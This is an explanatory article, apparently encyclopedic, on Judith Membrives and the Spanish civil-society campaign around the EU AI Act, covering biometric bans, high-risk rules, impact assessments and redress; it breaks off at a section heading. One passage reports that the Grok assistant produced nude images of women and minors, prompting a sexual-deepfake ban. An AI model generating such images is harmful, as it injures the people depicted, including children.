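# Judith Membrives and the Spanish civil-society campaign on the EU AI Act

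## Who Judith Membrives is and how the Spanish coalition was formed

Judith Membrives i Llorens is a technologist and university teacher in Catalonia who took part in a Spanish civil-society campaign over the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). She worked on the impact of digitalisation at Lafede.cat, a Catalan federation of global-justice organisations, and was a spokesperson for Algorights, a network that promotes civic participation in AI and human rights. From September 2022, the two groups and their allies lobbied the Spanish government on how it would supervise AI in Spain and what positions it would take in EU negotiations. Spain's positions mattered because it was about to take over the rotating presidency of the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, as the Act was being finalised.

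### From interface design to digital rights

Membrives worked in digital product design before moving into AI policy. According to World IA Day's *Judith Membrives i Llorens*, an undated volunteer profile, she advised mostly start-ups on user experience at the UXLab of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, and lectured at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), an online university. She had completed three years of a philosophy degree before graduating in communication, and later returned to philosophy for a master's at the UOC.

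Her thesis, *Nous inquilins a la llar* ("New tenants in the home"), dated 27 June 2021, is about people who live with Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant (Membrives i Llorens, 2021). She planned in-depth interviews with users, held remotely because of the pandemic, and compared them with two schools of thought. Transhumanists want to transform the human condition by merging it with technology, while critical posthumanists argue that this merely perpetuates existing power relations. Her starting hypothesis was that Silicon Valley's transhumanism passes into the devices people keep at home and shapes how people relate to those devices.

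It is unclear when she joined Lafede.cat. The earliest dated evidence of her there is an online talk on Thursday 30 March, almost certainly in 2023, for a Catalan network of digital-access centres. Xarxa Punt TIC's *Artificial intelligence, human rights and education* reports that she told the audience that human beings make AI and "therefore, there are power relations that cross these technologies". She added that databases record existing inequalities, and that people have to supervise the systems' weak points to keep those inequalities from growing. This is recognisably the idea of the thesis, applied to public policy instead of the home.

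The fullest biography of Membrives is in *AI, Rights and Democracy*, a programme from Canòdrom, a Barcelona centre for digital and democratic innovation. It adds that she taught design and philosophy of technology alongside her post, had close ties to grassroots hacktivist groups and was preparing doctoral research on AI. Canòdrom also included her, as Lafede.cat's digitalisation officer, in a panel on AI and journalism and posted a recording. Her last dated appearances in the campaign were at a public session in May 2024 and in a statement that August. Her current work is unclear.

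### The Act, and what a presidency can decide

Under the AI Act, obligations grow with the risk of the use. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems are legal, but most of the Act's obligations apply to them. Annex III lists the main high-risk areas of use, including hiring, policing, border control and access to public benefits. The provider, who develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market, must manage its risks and make human oversight possible. The deployer, who uses the system in its own work, also has duties. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules. Most other systems face almost no obligations under the Act, although the negotiators added separate rules for general-purpose models.

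The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own, with wider bans, on 14 June 2023. Trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, began the same day and produced a political deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024, the month that Laukyte (2024), in *Reflexión sobre los derechos fundamentales en la nueva Ley*, gives for the Act's approval. The Council followed in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Canals, 2024, *AI Act*).

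Spain held the Council presidency from July to December 2023. The presidency chairs most Council meetings, sets their agenda, drafts compromise texts and speaks for all the governments in the trilogues, so it has real influence over which points stay open and which the Council concedes. But it negotiates on a mandate from the other governments and has to go back to them when it wants to depart from that mandate. A final text needs a qualified majority in the Council (55% of the member states, with 65% of the EU's population) and then a majority in Parliament, so Spain could not have granted any of the campaign's demands on its own. The chair is also expected by custom to act as an honest broker, which makes it awkward to ask it to fight for one side's amendments.

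### Three texts in thirteen months

The campaign started with a domestic issue in 2022, when Spain was setting up AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, and had offered to serve as a pilot country for the new European rules. Seven groups drafted a public statement that September. They were Lafede.cat; Algorights; Algorace, which works on racism in AI; the Eticas foundation; Civio, a non-profit newsroom; an observatory on work, algorithms and society; and Komons. Fair Trials' *Spain* reports that more than 50 organisations backed the statement, while Statewatch's *Spain* reports 60. The Catalan version in Fair Trials' *Organitzacions de la societat civil reclamem la nostra participació* (2022) includes a link for further signatures, which may explain the difference. The signatories included archivists, taxi drivers and an association of pupils' families.

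The signatories welcomed the agency and wanted to help design it. They asked for an independent body with a transparent structure that would monitor the fairness of algorithms in the public and private sectors and hold their operators accountable for discrimination. They also asked for formal channels of dialogue with the government, but did not yet raise any clause of the AI Act.

This work led to IA Ciudadana ("Citizens' AI"), a coalition of groups concerned with the rights of migrants, consumers and workers, among others. In the European AI & Society Fund's undated *Interview with David Cabo from Civio*, Civio's co-director says the coalition's first goal was to communicate directly with the government, because openings for civil society had so far been limited.

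The campaign moved to the EU level with the letter of 17 May 2023. Eight organisations promoted it: six of the 2022 drafters, plus the Institut de Drets Humans de Catalunya and the consumer federation CECU. Komons, which had also been a drafter in 2022, signed the letter but did not promote it. Statewatch's *Open Letter to the Spanish Presidency of the Council* (2023) lists 61 numbered signatories, including Amnesty International, Oxfam Intermón and European Digital Rights, but the Hay Derecho foundation seems to appear twice, so there were probably 60. Building on a 2021 position of 123 European organisations, the signatories sought amendments to secure more bans, a stricter high-risk category, public registration and impact assessments, means of redress, and limits on the role of technical standards. They also asked the Spanish government for a high-level meeting with civil society before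 its presidency began, and for assurances on how it expected to secure the strongest protection of rights in the final text.

The campaigners say that the department of Carme Artigas, the secretary of state in charge of AI, met them in September 2022 and again in May 2023, and promised to develop an observatory on the social impact of algorithms in which civil society would have a direct and formal part. Cabo told the European AI & Society Fund that they had just had their second meeting with Artigas, and that it remained to be seen whether she would honour the promises to involve civil society in the agency. The May meeting may be the one the letter asked for, or it may have taken place a few days before the letter. The known promises were about Spanish institutions, and no public reply from the government to the letter's five points on the AI Act has come to light. The timing was poor,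 because twelve days after the letter Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called an early election for July, and Spain then had a caretaker government for most of its presidency.

On 5 October 2023, two months before the deal, the coalition tried again. IA Ciudadana (2023), by then describing itself as 16 social organisations, published a declaration in Catalan, Spanish and English. It was shorter than the May letter and began with participation in AI policy, which the letter had scattered across several points. The high-risk category, impact assessments and the bans followed, while technical standards and redress were dropped. The coalition gave no reason for the changes, but perhaps it judged that a short list stood a better chance late in a negotiation.

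Membrives's name does not appear on any of the three texts. Organisations signed the statement and the letter, and the coalition issued the declaration. Lafede.cat and Algorights helped draft the statement and the letter, so it is fair to treat those two texts as positions she represented in her work, but not as evidence of her wording or her view on any single clause.

### The argument for a seat at the table

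IA Ciudadana argued that people must have a say in AI policy because AI systems affect their lives, rights and opportunities, and the whole population has a right to take part in public affairs that affect them. To have that say, the coalition argued, people need accessible information about what the regulators do and how to reach them.

Civio had a case that supported the opening premise. Spain uses software to decide which households get a subsidy on their electricity bill. Cabo told the European AI & Society Fund that Civio had built an online assistant for applicants, noticed inconsistent results and, after a long fight for the technical documents, proved there were mistakes in the scenarios used to validate the official program. The government refused to release the source code, so Civio went to court and won in the Supreme Court in 2025.

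The right to take part in public affairs also has a firm legal basis. Article 23 of the Spanish constitution guarantees it to citizens, either directly or through elected representatives. But a sceptic could reply that people already take part by voting. To justify a seat for civil society, the coalition needs to explain why elections are not enough. It argued that participation by a diverse public makes decisions fairer and more legitimate, which is plausible, but it offered no evidence. The 2022 statement gave a better reason, which is that these organisations know things the government does not. Cabo made this more concrete when he urged public bodies to consult affected communities and front-line social services while an automated system is still only being considered. These people are likely to encounter wrongly refused applicants long before the ministry does.

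The letter of May 2023 extended the argument to technical standards. Much of the Act is general, and European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, turn its requirements into specifications. A system that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so whoever writes the standard decides much of what the law means in practice. The signatories complained that industry dominates this work. They asked that nobody use technical standards to assess effects on fundamental rights, and that civil society get the means to take part in writing them.

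One can object that standards are specialist work and that NGOs represent only their members. Nobody elected Lafede.cat or CECU, and the 61 signatures show broad support among organisations but don't measure public support. The signatories themselves linked industry's dominance to the complexity of the process.

On expertise, the reply is that a standard on bias mixes technical questions with value judgements. Suppose it allowed a provider to call a benefits-screening system unbiased as long as its error rates for two groups differ by less than some margin. An engineer can measure the difference, but setting the margin means judging whom the state may wrongly turn away, and engineers have no special authority over that. Money and training can give NGOs some of the technical knowledge they lack. The demands in SinergiaCRM's *Inteligencia artificial, riesgos y oportunidades* (2023), a set of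 training slides that used IA Ciudadana as its example, included support for building up the digital capacities of social organisations.

The fact that NGOs are unelected is a good argument against giving them a veto. It is a much weaker argument against giving them a voice, which is what they asked for, and the company engineers on the standards committees are unelected too. The campaign left open who chooses the organisations. A consumer federation and a migrants' group may want different things from the same standard, and neither can simply speak for "those affected". The government found it easier to consult specialists. When AESIA began work in June 2024, the ministry launched an advisory council alongside it, which it presented in La Moncloa's *Meeting of the International Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2024) as a gathering of leading international experts.

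### Techno-solutionism and the news

IA Ciudadana demanded participation because it accused the industry of techno-solutionism, the attempt to solve complex social problems with technical tools without involving experts from several disciplines and the affected groups in their design and evaluation. The coalition said that this worsens inequality and that there was ample evidence of it, but cited none.

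Lafede.cat and the media observatory Mèdia.cat jointly produced a study of how the press covers AI. Aguiló and Zalduendo (2023), in *Com s'informa sobre Intel·ligència Artificial?*, collected 253 items on AI that seven outlets published in the first half of 2022. They coded an item as techno-solutionist if it described only AI's benefits, and as taking a broad or rights-based approach if it also mentioned limits, risks or effects. Of the 253 items, 185 (73.1%) were techno-solutionist. Company sources appeared in 41.9% of the items and were the only sources in 21.7%, while civil-society sources appeared in about 17%.

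The coding is crude. A short report on a new tool for detecting breast cancer counts as techno-solutionist unless it adds a caveat, and a single mention of bias can move an article to the other category. *La Vanguardia* supplied 107 of the items and *Ara* only three. The sample also predates ChatGPT, which changed the coverage of AI a great deal, and one of the two publishers was campaigning on the issue. Even so, a fair amount of recoding would not reverse a lead of 73 to 27.

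The study is evidence about news coverage, not about whether the technology works or whom it harms. Aguiló and Zalduendo advised reporters to distinguish AI for reading medical images, whose effectiveness they regarded as scientifically proven, from AI for recognising emotions, which they called highly questioned. The study therefore does little to support the claim that technical fixes deepen inequality. It better supports the claim about participation, since people who mostly read about a technology's benefits, often from the firms that sell it, are poorly placed to argue over its rules.

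Canòdrom's *Changes at "How does the AI Act affect us?"*, the edit log of an event page, lists Membrives and Anabel Arias as speakers at a public session in Barcelona on 31 May 2024, from 10:00 to 11:30, ten days after the Council's final vote on the Act. Canòdrom, Algorights and the Decidim association organised it. Membrives and Arias were to explain the law, then open a debate with specialists in technology and policy from across Spain. An early version of the notice introduced both as members of Algorights, and a later one listed Membrives under Algorights and Arias under CECU. The questions in the notice were how the Act protects people, whether it affects everyone equally and whether anyone can really feel safe under it. The log shows that the session was planned but not whether it took place, and no recording of it has surfaced.

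## Bans on biometric surveillance and other uses of AI

The letter of May 2023 put bans first. Its Spanish text, Amnesty International's *Carta a la Presidencia Española del Consejo de la Unión Europea* (2023), asked for Article 5 to be expanded to prohibit six practices completely: remote biometric identification in public spaces, crime prediction, certain uses in migration control, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and manipulation. In October IA Ciudadana repeated all of these except biometric categorisation, and said that these uses violate the rights to privacy, free expression, association and non-discrimination.

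### What remote biometric identification is

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 17*, part of the Act's explanatory text, defines biometric identification as establishing who a person is by comparing their biometric data with the data of people in a database. It is remote when it works without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance. Unlocking a phone is different. The phone compares one face with one stored template and checks only whether they match, which is verification, and the owner has chosen to take part. A camera over a square can compare every passing face with thousands of stored ones, and the passers-by may not know about it.

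In real-time use, the system captures and identifies faces with no significant delay, so police can act while the person is still there. In post use, it identifies faces later, from recordings. The ban proposed in the letter covered both uses in public spaces, by private companies as well as the police, "sin excepciones" (without exceptions).

### The argument for a full ban

The signatories gave little argument for this beyond the danger of mass surveillance. Put together with what allied groups wrote, the case runs roughly as follows:

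1. Remote identification makes everyone in a public place traceable.
2. People who know they can be traced are less willing to assemble and speak freely.
3. Any exception requires the authorities to install equipment that can then identify anyone.
4. Therefore only a ban without exceptions protects people in public places.

To find one wanted person in a crowd, facial recognition software has to scan every face in it. It can identify only the people whose photographs are in its database. If police load only the photograph of a missing child, everyone else stays anonymous, provided the system is set to discard faces that don't match. Someone can change that setting, however. Spain already holds photographs of nearly all its adult citizens for the compulsory identity card, and these could be used to build a much larger database.

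The claim about deterrence has less support. Reclaim Your Face, a European coalition against biometric mass surveillance, warned in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that such systems could jeopardise people's rights to attend a protest, get reproductive healthcare or even sit on a bench. Neither the coalition nor the Spanish signatories cited any measurement of how many people stay at home because of cameras. Some deterrent effect is still plausible, and it may not depend much on what the police do, because a demonstrator cannot see whether a camera is running face recognition or whether a judge has approved it. Safeguards she cannot observe would do little to reassure her, and a well-known total ban would be easier to trust.

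The point about equipment supports a ban on permanent live networks better than a ban on every use. A city that connects its cameras to a recognition system to look for missing children can use the same system for other searches by changing the watchlist. EDRi, the European Digital Rights network, made a similar objection to the December 2023 deal, arguing that even narrow conditions "create a path" to dangerous uses. But police can also bring in mobile cameras for a day, and they can search recordings from ordinary CCTV cameras.

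Supporters of police use wanted exceptions for particular cases. In Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to add exceptions for terrorist attacks and missing people, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. Governments wanted exemptions for serious crimes such as child sexual exploitation and terrorism, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU agrees landmark artificial intelligence rules*. The letter's position has a real drawback in such cases, because a ban without exceptions would stop the police from using biometric surveillance at a railway station to look for a child who had just been abducted. The signatories did not address this drawback.

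Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on a fourth, that legal limits on the equipment will fail. Few people believe that about phone taps. Telephone companies permanently maintain the means to intercept calls, and most people accept that a judge may sometimes authorise it. The comparison is imperfect, because a tap targets one line while a live face search scans everybody who walks past, but the campaign still needs to show why a judge's approval would not be enough. A rule with prior approval, a short list of purposes and no permanent live network would address much of the worry about tracing and still let police search for an abducted child. It would do less for demonstrators who cannot tell which rule the police are following.

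### What Spain proposed from the chair

Spain inherited very different positions from Parliament and the Council. Parliament wanted a full ban on live biometric identification, and would have let police search recordings only for serious crimes and with judicial approval. The Council's text allowed live identification to investigate any offence carrying at least five years in prison, and extended remote identification to threats to critical infrastructure or health, according to a briefing summarised in Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*. The Council's text also excluded border areas from its definition of public spaces.

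On 3 November 2023, the offices of Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, circulated a text that replaced the full ban on live biometric surveillance with strict conditions. ID Tech Wire's *Compromise AI Act Would Drop Biometric Ban* (2023) reports that the text followed a similar proposal from the Spanish presidency. Parliament was considering the change in exchange for concessions elsewhere. Later that month, the presidency suggested that the other governments make some of these concessions by accepting bans on the bulk scraping of facial images, emotion recognition at work and in education, biometric categorisation by sensitive data, and predictive policing of individuals, according to a news brief reposted in apDC's *AI Act's COREPER mandates, CRA final agreement* (2023). The governments' ambassadors were reluctant to compromise on the prohibitions.

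This is the best evidence of Spain's own stance. Spain moved Parliament away from the campaign's position on live identification, but it also tried to bring the governments closer to the campaign's position on several other bans.

The Council's text for the last trilogue, which Henning published in full in *The Member States' Wish List*, was harsher. It would have allowed live searches for suspects in 19 categories of offence, with a judge's prior approval or, in urgent cases, a request for approval within 48 hours. To search recordings, the police would only have had to notify two authorities that they were using such a system. They could also have categorised people by religion or political opinion if that characteristic was directly linked to a specific crime. Spain presented these terms as chair, on behalf of all the governments, so they don't show what Spain itself preferred.

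In the deal of 8 December, Parliament gave up the full ban on live use and won a limit on recordings. Police could search recordings only for a person convicted or suspected of a serious crime, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. That limit did not survive when officials turned the political deal into legal articles. The Council, still under Spain's presidency, finished a full draft on 22 December. Svenja Hahn, a liberal German MEP, objected that the draft let police use retrospective face recognition without court approval, as Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'* reports. Reclaim Your Face complained that Spanish representatives had promised there would be no substantive changes after the deal. It blamed pressure from the governments, reportedly led by France, which was preparing for the Paris Olympics.

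### The final rules

Article 5 bans police from using live remote identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces from the official text:

- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
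- to locate or identify a suspect in an offence that is listed in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Annex II has 16 categories of offence. Computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods, which were on the Council's list, are gone.

Each use needs its own authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. In an emergency the police can start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, half the time the Council had proposed, and stop if it is refused. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, although registration can wait in an emergency. Each exception applies in a country only once that country passes a law allowing it. Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, called this only an "in-principle prohibition" in an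 analysis quoted by Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*. The description is fair, but the ban applies in full in any country that passes no such law.

Article 5 does not ban live identification by private companies. Their systems count as high-risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts their use of biometric data. For example, Biometric Update reports that in May 2023, the month of the letter, Spain's data-protection agency fined the organiser of Barcelona's Mobile World Congress about $220,000 for using facial recognition to control visitors' entry.

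The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets duties for deployers, covers searches of recordings. Police who search recordings for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority can grant it if a court can review the decision. The offence no longer has to be serious. Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Hahn's complaint therefore fits only part of the final text. Member states may pass stricter laws.

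### A search at a demonstration

Suppose police in Barcelona are looking for a man suspected of armed robbery and hear that he will join a march of 20,000 people. Armed robbery is listed in Annex II of the Act, so if Spain had passed the necessary law, a judge could authorise live facial recognition to find him, limited to the route and hours of the march. The cameras would scan all 20,000 marchers. If the software wrongly matched one face in a thousand, it would flag about 20 innocent people and, at best, the one suspect. The Act forbids any decision that harms a person legally based on the match alone, so officers would have to check each match, and they might well do so by stopping and questioning people in the middle of the protest.

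If the man were suspected only of smashing a shop window, the police could not use live identification to find him, because criminal damage is not listed in Annex II. Most minor protest offences are not listed there either. This substantial protection partly answers the fear that governments will use the exceptions to identify protesters.

The next day the rules are much looser. A recording shows someone breaking the window, and officers compare that face with a police database to get a name. This looks like an initial identification, which needs no authorisation. If they then want to trace the named suspect through the rest of the day's footage, they have to request authorisation. They may not run every marcher's face through the database just to learn who attended, because Article 26 forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person. It is less clear whether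 they could run the faces of the 200 people standing near the broken window, since that search would have some link to an offence.

The ban the letter called for would have covered all of these searches. Officers could still have watched the footage, compared photographs by eye and asked witnesses, but these methods are slower and limit how many people they can identify. That limit matters most for recordings, because the cameras are already running and an automated search takes little effort. The campaign's case is stronger for recordings than for live use, since the emergency argument about the abducted child mostly concerns live cameras and the final law is weakest on recordings.

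The conditions for recordings do not apply yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the Article 26 duties for systems in Annex III, and gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. Until then, police searches of recordings depend on national law and the EU's data-protection directive for law enforcement, which permits biometric processing only where strictly necessary. The ban on live use has applied since 2 February 2025.

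### Crime prediction, emotions, categories and manipulation

The Commission's original proposal banned certain forms of manipulation but not crime prediction, emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. Parliament's amendments added bans on those three, as *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains, and the final Act included them in a narrower form than the letter demanded. On 4 February 2025, the Commission published guidelines on all the prohibitions. They are 135 pages long and not binding, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, but they give companies and regulators worked examples.

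The letter called for a ban on police, courts and administrative authorities using AI to predict offences. The Act bans assessing a person's risk of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits, so a system may still support an assessment if an officer already has objective, verifiable facts linking the person to a crime. The ban also generally does not cover software that predicts which streets will see burglaries, although sending more patrols to a neighbourhood affects the people who live there. The Act is still stronger than the Council's last proposal, which would only have stopped police from opening an investigation of someone based on a prediction alone.

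The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. Using the same software on callers is legal, though high-risk, as is police use of systems meant to detect lies. Reclaim Your Face say these police systems have no credible scientific basis. The line the negotiators drew is hard to defend. If the technology is banned because it is unreliable and because workers and pupils are in a weak position to refuse it, both reasons apply at least as strongly to someone in a police interview.

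Some systems infer people's attention or mood without identifying them, such as a shop display that changes with a customer's expression. In *Riesgos para los derechos fundamentales en tratamientos biométricos no identificantes*, Escajedo San-Epifanio concludes that such real-time inferences can pose high risks that the Act does not address systematically. She argues that, in practice, this leaves prevention to the GDPR and data-protection authorities.

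Biometric categorisation means sorting people by traits inferred from their bodies. The Act prohibits systems that do this to deduce an individual's race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The letter had also asked for a ban on using such systems to track and judge people in public spaces, and on sorting them by any protected characteristic. The Act's list omits sex, age and disability. The Act exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, including by the police. Reclaim Your Face reads this as permission to sort people in CCTV footage by skin colour.

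The campaign came closest to getting what it wanted on manipulative AI. The original proposal banned a manipulative system only if it was intended to distort behaviour and caused physical or psychological harm. The consumer federation CECU, in its *Breve análisis del texto final del Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial*, welcomed the wider final text, which also covers systems that distort behaviour unintentionally and people made vulnerable by their social or economic situation. The harm still has to be significant, and proving that a system caused it will often be difficult.

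### The prohibitions of 2026

In January 2026, Spain returned to Article 5, this time as an ordinary member state, and proposed a ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes. It did so after Grok, the assistant on the social network X, produced nude images of women and minors. Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed to the ban on 7 May, according to La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026). The two new prohibitions cover realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026.

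Under the European Union regulation, a provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose. The May 2023 letter had not asked for either ban. Both bans were easier for governments to accept than a ban on face recognition, because they target apps and their users rather than a tool that the police want.

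Spain is still setting up its enforcement of the Act. In July 2025 its data-protection agency said it could already enforce the Act's bans where a system processes personal data, even before national law formalised its powers, according to MLex's *Spain's data protection authority ready to enforce AI Act's bans* (2025). The government approved a draft organic law on AI on 26 May 2026 and sent it to parliament. The draft would give most supervision of areas including biometrics to AESIA, the data-protection agency and the judiciary's governing council, depending on the sector, according to Linklaters' *Spain approves draft AI governance law*.

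## Impact assessments, high-risk rules and redress for affected people

The rest of the campaign's demands concerned AI that the Act permits, above all high-risk systems, which are subject to most of its obligations. In the May 2023 letter, published by Amnesty International, the signatories asked that every system listed in Annex III count as high-risk "sin más" (with no further conditions). Parliament and the Council were both moving towards an extra test, which the signatories warned would create legal uncertainty, lead countries to apply the Act differently and give providers too much discretion. In October IA Ciudadana compared the test to letting the wolf decide whether to guard the hens.

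### Which systems count as high-risk

The coalition lost this argument. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it has no material influence on a decision. To qualify, it must meet at least one of four conditions. In a Spanish ministry that decides which households get a discount on their electricity bills, they might cover software that does the following:

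- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detects patterns in past decisions, such as an official who refuses unusually many applicants, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating an applicant's papers.

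None of these exemptions covers profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person's finances, health, behaviour or similar traits. Suppose the ministry buys a machine-learning program that uses a household's data to estimate whether it is poor enough for the discount. The program is high-risk whatever its provider thinks, because Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, and this one profiles the applicants. CECU considered the profiling rule a gain but thought the classification as a whole left too many gaps.

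The case for a filter is that the high-risk duties, which include data-quality controls and detailed technical documentation, are heavy, and imposing them on a translation tool would cost a lot and protect almost nobody. A careful reading of Annex III would already exclude many trivial tools, since software that sorts documents does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. But some entries are looser, such as the one on courts, which covers systems that help judges research facts and law and could include a fairly ordinary search tool. Under the coalition's version, providers would still have had to judge for themselves whether their products fell within Annex III.

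The coalition had a stronger case about who checks the provider's judgement. Parliament's 2023 text would have required providers to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to object. Under the final Act, no one has to approve a provider's claim to an exemption in advance. The provider only has to document its reasoning before it sells the system, and enter the system in a public EU database. The authority can demand the document, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules.

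The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, keeps this database registration. Providers must still state which of the four conditions they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their grounds. A consumer group could therefore see that a company calls its benefits software "preparatory", but it would have to persuade the authority to find out why.

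The May letter also called for all deployers to register the high-risk systems they use, and for public authorities to register every AI system they use, whatever its risk level. Under Article 49, providers must register high-risk systems and public authorities must register their use of them. Private deployers do not have to register anything, and public authorities do not have to register their use of systems that are not high-risk, such as a town hall chatbot.

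### The fundamental rights impact assessment

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) requires a deployer to study, before using a system, how that use may affect people's rights. It overlaps with two other duties. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the product's life and reduce foreseeable risks through its design, but the provider may know little about where customers will use the product. The GDPR also requires whoever controls the personal data to carry out a data-protection impact assessment if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

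For the electricity discount, the provider would test how often the program misjudges a household. The data-protection assessment would cover whether the ministry needs each applicant's tax records and who can see them. The FRIA would identify which groups are likely to lose the discount by mistake, how that would affect them and how they could get the decision corrected. These two assessments overlap a good deal, and the 2026 amendments let a deployer copy parts of the data-protection assessment into the FRIA or refer to them.

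The letter demanded that every deployer of a high-risk system carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), involve civil society and affected people in it, and publish the result in the EU database. IA Ciudadana repeated this demand in October. Parliament had adopted a similar duty that summer, but the final Article 27 is narrower. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary company that screens job applicants with AI does not need a FRIA, although hiring is a high-risk area.

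The ministry in the example does need one. Before first using the program, it has to describe:

1. the process in which it will use the program;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the groups of people likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them;
5. how people will oversee the program;
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

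The ministry sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, using a template from the EU's AI Office. As a public authority, it must also enter a summary in the public database. A bank or insurer notifies the market surveillance authority but does not have to publish anything. Under Recital 96, deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, but they are not required to.

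Cost is a better argument for a shorter assessment for small firms than for the narrower scope, which exempts nearly all private employers, including those that reject thousands of applicants a year. A small firm that buys a standard hiring tool may have little to add to the provider's own analysis, and a badly made FRIA is just another form to fill in. Publishing a finished assessment also costs little. The deployer could remove trade secrets and security details, and outsiders could still check whether the deployer had overlooked a group of people.

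### Whether deployers can wait for harm

CECU complained that deployers would only have to mitigate risks after they had materialised. The complaint stems from the sixth item, which covers the measures a deployer will take "in the case of the materialisation of those risks". The ministry must have the plan before it starts, but the plan can consist entirely of what it will do after the risks materialise. Article 27 does not require it to drop a program with a bad assessment. Parliament's version would have required a deployer to refrain from using the system if it could not find a way to mitigate the risks.

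CECU's claim is wrong, though, as a description of everything a deployer must do. Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system and, where they control the input data, to make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also suspend use and inform the provider and the authority if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A fairer criticism is that a deployer can complete the FRIA itself without having to change anything as a result.

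In January 2025 the Catalan Data Protection Authority published a more demanding FRIA method, developed with the law professor Alessandro Mantelero, along with examples from real projects. For each right, the assessor rates the likelihood and severity of harm, chooses measures to reduce the risk and then rates the risk that remains. For the electricity discount, the ministry might find that the program often misreads widows' pensions. It could have an official check every refusal of a widow, then estimate how many wrongful refusals would still get through. A deployer that follows the method therefore has to think about prevention before it starts using the system. However, the method is voluntary, and a deployer can comply with Article 27 by doing much less.

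### Explanation, complaint and collective claims

The May letter asked for several rights that would help people whom the program wrongly refuses, such as a widow who is entitled to the discount. The Act grants some of these rights.

| Demand in May 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|
| An explanation of decisions made with any AI system the Act covers | Only for significant decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III (Article 86) |
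| A right to object to the decision | Not in the Act |
| A complaint to a national authority | Open to any person or organisation that has grounds to suspect a breach (Article 85) |
| Court action against the deployer or the authority | No new right, but existing remedies remain |
| Collective redress | For consumers, against businesses (Article 110) |
| Representation by public-interest groups | Only through those consumer actions |

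The ministry must tell the widow that it uses a high-risk system to help decide her case. If she believes the refusal harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. "The system found you ineligible" would hardly be enough. If the ministry tells her that the program counted a payment she never received, she has something to contest. The letter had also asked for explanations that children could understand, in the language the person requests and in forms accessible to people with disabilities, but Article 86 doesn't include these details.

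The widow can also complain to the supervisory authority, and an organisation such as Civio can do so in its own name. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the Act does not oblige it to decide her case. CECU noted that the negotiators had removed the right to take the authority to court. That leaves people with weaker redress than under the GDPR, which lets them sue a data-protection authority that ignores their complaint. She can still challenge the refusal in the Spanish administrative courts. If no human took part in the decision, the GDPR also restricts the decision and requires safeguards for her.

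Collective claims would not help her much. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the EU directive on representative actions, which lets qualified consumer organisations seek an injunction or compensation for many people at once. The directive covers harm by traders to consumers. CECU might use it against an insurer whose pricing system broke the Act, but a ministry that refuses a benefit is not acting as a trader. The campaign had asked for collective redress for everyone an AI system affects, but the redress it obtained largely excludes people who depend on public benefits.

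### BOSCO and the definition of AI

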